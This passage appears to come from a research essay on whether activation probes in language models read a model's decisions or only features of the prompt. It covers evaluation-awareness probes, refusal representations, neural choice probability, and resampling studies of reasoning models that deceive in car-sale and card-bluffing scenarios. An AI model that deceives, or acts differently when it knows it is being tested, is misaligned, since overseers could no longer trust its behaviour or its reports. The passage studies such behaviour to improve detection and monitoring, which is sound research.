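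Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on crossed data learned the underlying concept. The evidence for this is weaker, because the training and test prompts came from the same four sources. With thousands of activations as input, a linear probe could learn to recognize each source and its label. Very little besides its source marks the opening line of a dialogue as a test. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although these are test prompts too. Crossing seems to have stopped the probe from relying on format, but the probe may still rely on the source. Testing it on sources left out of training would be more informative.

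Matching the training prompts also doesn't help much if the test prompts are unmatched. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one was introduced as coming from a real user and the other from an AI evaluator. They tested the probe on distinguishing real chats from benchmark questions about honesty. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, but some of that performance could come from other differences between chats and benchmark questions.

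Heidari and colleagues also tested the probe within a single benchmark, where all the prompts come from the same source. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with whether the model's response mentioned being tested (rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer). However, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, so there was little variation to predict.

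### The same task with different framings

Even when the task is identical, the result can depend on how researchers word the part of the prompt that differs. Noël wrote six introductions that announced a test and six that described ordinary use, and placed them before the same task text. Pairing each test introduction with each ordinary-use introduction gave 36 contrasts. For each contrast, Noël computed a probe direction in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the directions on the same 400 prompts by how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer.

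Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in these scores. Larger models tended to score higher on 21 contrasts and lower on 15. For example, one test introduction described a trial monitored by an oversight team. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size was 0.94 when Noël contrasted it with an introduction about an agent midway through a job, and −0.82 when the contrast was with a private everyday chat.

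With only four models, such trends could arise by chance. But when Noël split the 400 prompts in half, the trends in the two halves correlated at 0.78 across the 36 contrasts, so the trends depend substantially on the wording.

The probe directions also depended on the wording. Noël measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two directions from the same contrast but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different contrasts.

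The models account for little of the variance partly because their average scores over all contrasts differed by only 0.023. But the contrasts also ranked the models differently, so a study that uses only one contrast can't establish which model scores higher. Noël estimates that unlimited test prompts would raise the reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.018 to 0.021, whereas unlimited contrasts would raise it to 0.54. These figures come from one small family of models, but the models' share of the variance was also small in two other families.

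A probe trained on minimal pairs that differ by a single edit could have the same problem, because its direction may represent that edit. One check is to try other wordings. Gong and colleagues tested their tool-call vector on 160 requests that had no action verb but still led Qwen3-8B to call a tool, including statements like "I haven't gotten to ... yet". Subtracting the vector prevented 93.1% of these calls. At one and a half times the strength, it prevented all of them, compared with 16.2% for a random vector of the same length.

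### Crossing the request with the available tool

To separate the wording of the request from the model's choice, Gong and colleagues paired each of two verbs with each of two tools and gave Qwen3-8B 100 requests for each of the four pairs. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to a tool call.

| Request | Tool that writes files | Tool that submits reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Write" | 100% | 34% |
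| "Review" | 4% | 100% |

The model called a tool for 238 of the 400 requests, so always predicting a call would be 59.5% accurate. A predictor that uses only the verb or only the tool can't do better.

Suppose a probe is trained on prompts that offer the writing tool, and learns that "write" leads to a call and "review" doesn't. If it detects only the verb, it will rank the requests almost backwards when the reviewing tool is offered instead, with an AUROC of about 0.13. To predict the model's choices with both tools, the probe has to change its prediction for the same request when the tool changes.

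Crossing verbs with tools removes the shortcut from each feature alone, but a predictor that uses both can still do well from the prompt, without activations. A linear classifier could reach 82.5% accuracy by predicting a call for everything except review requests with the writing tool. A rule that predicts a call whenever the verb fits the tool would be 90.5% accurate.

The "write" requests with the reviewing tool are therefore the most useful group for finding a decision, because the model called the tool for 34 of them and not for the other 66. All 100 requests have the same verb and tool, so a probe that separated the 34 from the 66 would have to use the rest of the prompt or the way the model processes it.

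Comparing layers helps show what a probe can be detecting. In the paired coding prompts, the verb was detectable long before the two versions separated along the tool-call direction. To trace the choice, Gong and colleagues took activations from the version that led to a tool call and copied them into the other version. In early layers, copying affected the choice mainly at the verb's token, and in later layers at the prompt's last token. At layer 24, copying the activations at the last token alone produced a call in every held-out pair. When they applied the output map to each layer's activations, the model's preference for the token that opens a call became clear at layer 27.

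A high probe score at layer 24 could therefore reflect the model's choice, but the verb may still be easy to detect there. Applying the crossed test at every layer could show which one the probe detects. A probe trained with the writing tool should fail on the reviewing tool at layer 1 and succeed around layer 24 if it detects the choice there.

The token position can matter as much as the layer. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They compared the activations for these exceptions with those for ordinary cases, in which the model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones.

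When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the user's instruction tended to resemble those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the full prompt, a few formatting tokens later, they tended to resemble those for other requests that the model answered. Activations for harmless requests that the model refused tended to resemble those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for other refused requests at the second.

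This is better evidence of a decision than the tests for evaluation awareness provide, because the labels include the model's own behavior. The formatting tokens are the same for every request, so the change between the two positions must come from the model's processing. But the harmful requests the model answered may share a feature the design didn't balance, such as milder wording, and the activations at the last token might reflect that feature.

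### What matching leaves in the prompts

Matching removes only the features that a researcher thinks of, and it is hard to think of them all even for artificial prompts. Sion gave Gemma 4 31B descriptions of small networks and asked it to choose between two routes. The probe had to identify a state on the route that the model did not choose, which in the first version of the task was the last state on that route. In all 300 trial networks, this was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt.

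The next version used a state partway along the route, but it had only one counterpart on the chosen route. A predictor could identify the chosen state and pick the other one, which worked for 81.8% of the pairs, compared with 68.8% for the probe. Sion then built pairs of prompts in which the answer changed while the model's choice stayed the same. Label frequencies still gave away the answer until Sion lengthened the dead ends in the networks. On the final pairs, the probe was 52.1% accurate, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The probe method could still identify how the chosen route continued with 75.6% accuracy, so the low score doesn't simply mean that the method was broken.

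Balancing each feature separately also leaves combinations of features unbalanced, as the example of verbs and tools shows. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that a model that can exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of them. Balancing every combination isn't practical, because even ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations.

Strict matching can leave a small and unusual set of prompts. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. One prompt asked about something made up or otherwise unanswerable, another asked for something sensitive, and the other two were close copies that a model should answer. The researchers started with 384 pairs of requests that a model should refuse. After they added the answerable copies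 and checked the wording, 269 complete sets remained. They kept only the 213 sets for which all six of their models refused both problematic prompts and answered both copies.

This last filter confirms that the prompts produce the intended behavior, but it also removes every case where the models disagree. In the remaining data, the type of prompt completely determines whether a model refuses. A probe was 95% to 96% accurate at distinguishing the unanswerable questions from their copies, but it could have done this by detecting made-up names.

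Testing the probes on the kind of refusal they weren't trained on is more informative. Probes trained on the sensitive requests were 80% to 86% accurate on the unanswerable questions, even though the reasons for refusing are different. This suggests that they detect something related to refusal in general. Probes trained on the unanswerable questions were only 58% to 63% accurate on the sensitive requests, so they seem to detect something more specific to unanswerable questions.

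Any wording that still differs between matched prompts can also be detected in the activations. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, made ten copies of each math question, identical except for one digit, and tried to identify that digit from the activations at the last token of the prompt. An ordinary probe was right 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When Merin first subtracted the average activations of the ten copies, average accuracy rose to between 79% and 88% in three models, and it was 92% to 97% in a fourth. In the fourth model, the method could also identify a digit or a color word in an added sentence unrelated to the problem.

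Matching prompts can make a small difference in wording much easier to detect, because the rest of the prompt no longer obscures it. We would expect even a probe that detects only the edited word to score high on minimal pairs. Researchers can remove every difference in wording only by comparing different answers to exactly the same prompt.

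## Whether a signal remains among different answers to one prompt

Sampling several answers to one prompt holds every feature of the prompt constant, including those researchers did not think to match. If a probe still ranks the runs that end in yes above those that end in no, its scores must depend on something that arose after the prompt.

A probe at the prompt's last token can't distinguish between different answers to the same prompt, because its input activations are the same on every run. Its AUROC among those answers is exactly 0.5, however strongly the model leans toward one of them. The runs first differ when sampling picks a different token. That token becomes new input to the model, but it is also visible in the text, so a fair baseline for a later probe has to read it too.

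### The best possible score on a 70/30 prompt

Suppose a model answers yes to a prompt 70% of the time, and a researcher collects 70 yes answers and 30 no answers. Before the first token, the best any predictor can do is give yes a probability of 70%. Guessing yes every time is right in 70 of the 100 runs. The 70% forecast has an average log loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50% forecast. Because the forecast is the same for every run, all 2,100 pairs of a yes run and a no run are ties.

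Suppose we add a second prompt, to which the model answers yes 30 times in 100. A perfect predictor gives each prompt its true rate. Of the 10,000 pairs of a yes run and a no run, it ranks 4,900 correctly and 900 incorrectly, and the other 4,200 are ties. Counting each tie as half correct, its AUROC is 0.70. That score looks mediocre, but it is the best a probe can do on these prompts before the first token. If a probe scored 0.85 on a large sample, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the experiment.

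After the first token, a predictor can tell some of the answers apart. Suppose half of the 100 answers to the first prompt begin with "Sure" and half with "Well", and that 45 of the "Sure" answers end in yes but only 25 of the "Well" answers do. A predictor that uses the first word has an AUROC of 0.74 among these answers, though its accuracy is still 70% because the "Well" answers split evenly between yes and no. A probe on the activations at that word can't do better than someone who reads the word.

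The design only uses prompts that lead to both outcomes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the chance that *r* attempts include both a success and a failure as

1 − *q*ʳ − (1 − *q*)ʳ

Four attempts have a 75% chance of including both answers for a 70/30 prompt, but only a 19% chance for a 95/5 prompt. A prompt that always gets a yes supplies no pairs, although its answer is the most settled in advance. So a score near 0.5 among repeated answers means only that the probe can't predict how one run will differ from another. The model may still have made a decision before it started to write.

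The way the rates are estimated can also distort the result. To avoid using a run's own outcome, a researcher might score each run by the share of yes answers among the *other* runs. With seven yes answers in ten runs, each yes run then scores 6/9 and each no run scores 7/9. Every no run ranks above every yes run, so the AUROC is 0. Bulut points out that such an estimate varies between attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't depend on the question alone.

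### Choice probability

Neuroscientists have compared responses to repeated stimuli in this way for decades. In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (1996), Britten, Newsome and colleagues had four macaques watch a patch of moving dots for two seconds. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest appeared at random. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded single neurons in area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. Each neuron responded most strongly to one direction, called its preferred direction.

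When few or none of the dots moved together, a monkey's choices varied between presentations of the same kind of stimulus, and so did the neuron's firing rate. The researchers defined choice probability as the chance that the neuron fired more on a trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on one where it chose the opposite direction. This is the same measure as the AUROC among repeated answers to one prompt, with the firing rate as the score.

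The average choice probability over 299 neurons was about 0.55, and neurons fired about 7% more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. Only about a quarter of the neurons had a choice probability that differed significantly from 0.5 when tested individually. *Processing of motion boundary orientation in macaque V2* (2021) reports a similar average, 0.59, for a small group of neurons in another visual area.

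At first, the computer placed the dots afresh each time it presented the same kind of stimulus, so some trials happened to contain slightly more motion in one direction. This could have affected both the neuron and the monkey. Britten and colleagues therefore repeated exactly the same dot pattern for 43 neurons, and compared fixed and varying patterns in another 24. Choice probability was about the same with fixed patterns as with varying ones, and still above 0.5. Urai and Murphy (2016) write in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities* that the neurons carry information about the decision beyond what is in the stimulus.

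A neuron might still play no part in the decision and only fluctuate along with others that do, so *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* describes a choice probability as circumstantial evidence. As further evidence, Britten and colleagues found that the average choice probability fell slightly below 0.5 when they moved the dots out of the region to which a neuron responds. The difference in firing also appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the neuron's response and then stayed constant, which they took as a sign that the neurons feed into the decision and don't just reflect it.

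The comparison with language models fails in one important respect, the source of the randomness. A monkey's neurons vary between identical trials because of noise inside the brain, so they can differ before the monkey has done anything visible. In a language model, the randomness enters only through the tokens that the software draws, which anyone can read. Researchers can test whether a probe predicts the outcome better than other readers of the same text up to that point.

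### Early signs in repeated runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs by the same AI agent on the same task. Early in a run, monitors, including probes on activations, were at or barely above chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. Typical choice probabilities are similar, but they come from a single neuron, while a probe combines thousands of activations. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents. The researchers estimate that stopping unpromising runs early becomes worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

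A probe trained on runs from many tasks will mostly learn which tasks are hard, so it may fail to separate runs of the same task because of how it was trained, even if a signal exists. To check whether this explained the early probe's failure on runs of the same problem, Bulut trained a second probe to tell such runs apart. It picked up only a small average signal, most of which came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong.

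In another test, Bulut started with a predictor that used only the question and added 15 measures of the first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty and the geometry of its activations. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain, −0.054 to 0.167, is too wide to rule out a moderate effect. Early signals should also be weak if the model has not yet sampled most of the tokens that will decide the outcome.

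### Correct and incorrect answers to the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, by Jan Kirin, contains the most detailed test so far in its November 2026 version. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. In each logic question, the model used a few facts and rules to judge whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

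Kirin sampled four answers to each of 1,164 questions and trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer would be correct. The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer, and Kirin left out answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens. The held-out questions supplied 73 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The table shows how often each predictor ranked the correct answer higher.

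| Predictor | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the tokens and question features | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 62% |
| Activations, log-probabilities and question features | 69% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned to read the text | 72% |
| Activations | 74% |
| Word and letter sequences in the text | 75% |

The log-probabilities measure how likely the model considered the tokens it sampled. The question features, such as the number of steps in the proof, are the same for both answers in a pair, so they can't help rank them. The probe therefore has information that neither the question's difficulty nor the model's confidence provides. The sample is small, with 73 pairs from 43 questions, and the 95% interval for the probe's score runs from 64% to 83%. However, when Kirin scored every answer with a probe that had not trained on that answer's question,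 71% of all 237 pairs were ranked correctly.

But a simple classifier on the visible text does equally well. The text already contains whatever distinguishes the correct answers, so on these questions the probe gives no evidence of a hidden decision. On an earlier set of questions, the probe beat DeBERTa by about 10 points over all pairs, but DeBERTa scored slightly higher on the 57 held-out pairs.

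The signal may also reflect how quickly an answer reaches its conclusion more than whether it is correct. In 78% of the pairs, the incorrect answer reached its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. Kirin suggests that the model may be moving quickly toward a wrong answer, and that this is detectable in its first 48 tokens.

The result also does not clearly extend to other cases. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on the GSM8K math word problems and 57% of 102 pairs on a related model. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

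Kirin also trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose, which is closer to reading a decision. On 155 answers that turned out to be wrong, the probe predicted the *correct* option 70% of the time and the model's eventual choice only 17% of the time. Among pairs of answers to one question that ended in different options, it matched each answer to its own option 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The probe had apparently learned to extract the correct answer. Since the model usually chooses that answer, the probe could score well across questions without detecting the model's choice.

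### When the baseline disappears from the comparison

Kirin's paper also corrects an easy error to make when measuring what activations add to simpler features. Earlier versions put 24,576 activations and a handful of surface features into one vector, then compressed it to the few dimensions that preserved the most variation. Because the activations so outnumbered the surface features, the surface features kept almost no weight (0.011% in one data set). The "combined" probe was in effect a probe on activations alone, and both probes had an AUROC of 0.758 on the first set of answers.

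The reported gain of 0.243 therefore compared activations with token confidence and did not measure what they add to it. This probably mattered little in that case, because token confidence was hardly better than guessing. The mistake can exaggerate or hide a contribution, and it matters more with a strong baseline. On the second set of questions, log-probabilities and question features scored 0.681 and activations scored 0.683, so the faulty method would have shown a gain of about 0.002. Kirin now compresses only the activations and adds the other features afterwards, which gives a combined score of 0.734 and a gain of 0.053, although the interval for that gain still narrowly includes zero.

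### Whether the competitor reads what the model has written

Mendi and Bent's probe barely beat a word-count classifier before the model reasoned about whether to join a conversation, but beat it by a wide margin at the end of the reasoning. According to the paper's appendix, the classifier read only the conversation in both comparisons, not the reasoning.

The probe's jump therefore doesn't show that the activations contain anything the written reasoning lacks. Mendi and Bent give this warning about another of their probes, which predicts the model's stated reason for speaking, and it applies equally to the probe for the decision. The test also compares different conversations rather than repeated answers to the same one.

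Another part of their work does use repeated answers. While training the model by reinforcement learning, they sampled eight responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8. In about 15 of 16 groups, all eight earned the same reward, which with only two options usually means that the model made the same choice every time. If the probe experiments used similar settings, randomness can't explain the low score before reasoning. The conversation mostly settled the decision, but a linear probe couldn't extract it until the model had worked it out in writing. (At a temperature of 1.0, with 16 responses per prompt, only about 3 of 16 groups agreed, so how much a prompt settles depends on the sampling.)

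Mendi and Bent also tested whether the written reasoning influences the choice. Replacing all of it with neutral filler changed 40.3% of decisions, and cutting it off halfway changed 27.7%. The first half therefore makes the model's eventual decision more likely, even though the probe could barely detect that decision at the halfway point.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) checked for visible cues word by word. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in only ten. For 16 runs that ended in "walk" and six that ended in "drive", Jo had a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, predict the coming answer from the activations.

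Just before the recommendation, this second model output "walk" for 10 of the 16 walk runs and 5 of the 6 drive runs. As a predictor of walking, the method has an AUROC of about 0.40, which is no different from guessing with so few runs. The runs also came from several system prompts, so this isn't an exact comparison of different answers to one prompt.

Jo's checks make it unlikely that the second model was just copying nearby words. It output "walk" for 64 of the 102 short stretches of text that did not contain the word, and for 5 of the 8 that contained "drive" but not "walk". For activations from unrelated prompts, it output "walk" only 4 times in 23. Jo concludes that the model initially leans toward "walk" and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this.

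That would explain the drive runs, but so would a simpler account. The second model is itself a version of Qwen3-8B, so it may infer from the activations what the question is about and then give its own usual answer, which would be "walk" in both groups. Excluding nearby words wouldn't prevent this, because the activations could still carry information about the question. The second model's answers also depended heavily on how Jo phrased the request. In the 16 walk runs, given activations from the recommendation itself, it was right 11 times when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive", but only twice when asked what answer the model would give.

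### Resampling from the middle of a run

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, repeated the sampling at many points within each run. They placed four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception, such as selling a car with hidden defects or bluffing at cards. From each starting state, they kept one honest and one deceptive run. They then cut each run after selected sentences, sampled 50 continuations from each cut, and counted how many ended in deception.

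If 35 of the 50 do, the best forecast any predictor can make from the prompt and the text so far is about 70%. The method therefore estimates the best forecast a probe could make, with a standard error of up to seven percentage points. The researchers called a sentence a commitment to deception if it raised the rate by more than 30 percentage points. Between 16% and 58% of the deceptive runs contained such a sentence, depending on the model, and the first one came on average 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. In these runs, the outcome was still open when the reasoning began. But the researchers had kept only starting states that led to both outcomes, so the figures don't show how often a prompt determines the outcome from the start.

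They then trained classifiers to identify the committing sentences in four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers using word counts from the latest sentence or from all the reasoning so far had an AUROC of 0.470 to 0.544, compared with 0.645 to 0.714 for those using activations. The word-count classifiers were near chance even though they had the written reasoning, which Mendi and Bent's classifier did not.

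The test puts word counts at a disadvantage, though, because vocabulary from a card game helps little with used cars. Kirin's text classifier, which did as well as the activations, was trained and tested on the same kind of question. People could also see the commitments in the text. When Merrill and Srivastava showed online workers excerpts from deceptive runs, a majority predicted deception in 26% of cases if the excerpt stopped just before the committing sentence and in 79% if it included that sentence. The activations come from the end of the same sentence. The test therefore shows only that they beat word counts that don't transfer, and a language model fine-tuned to read the reasoning might match them.
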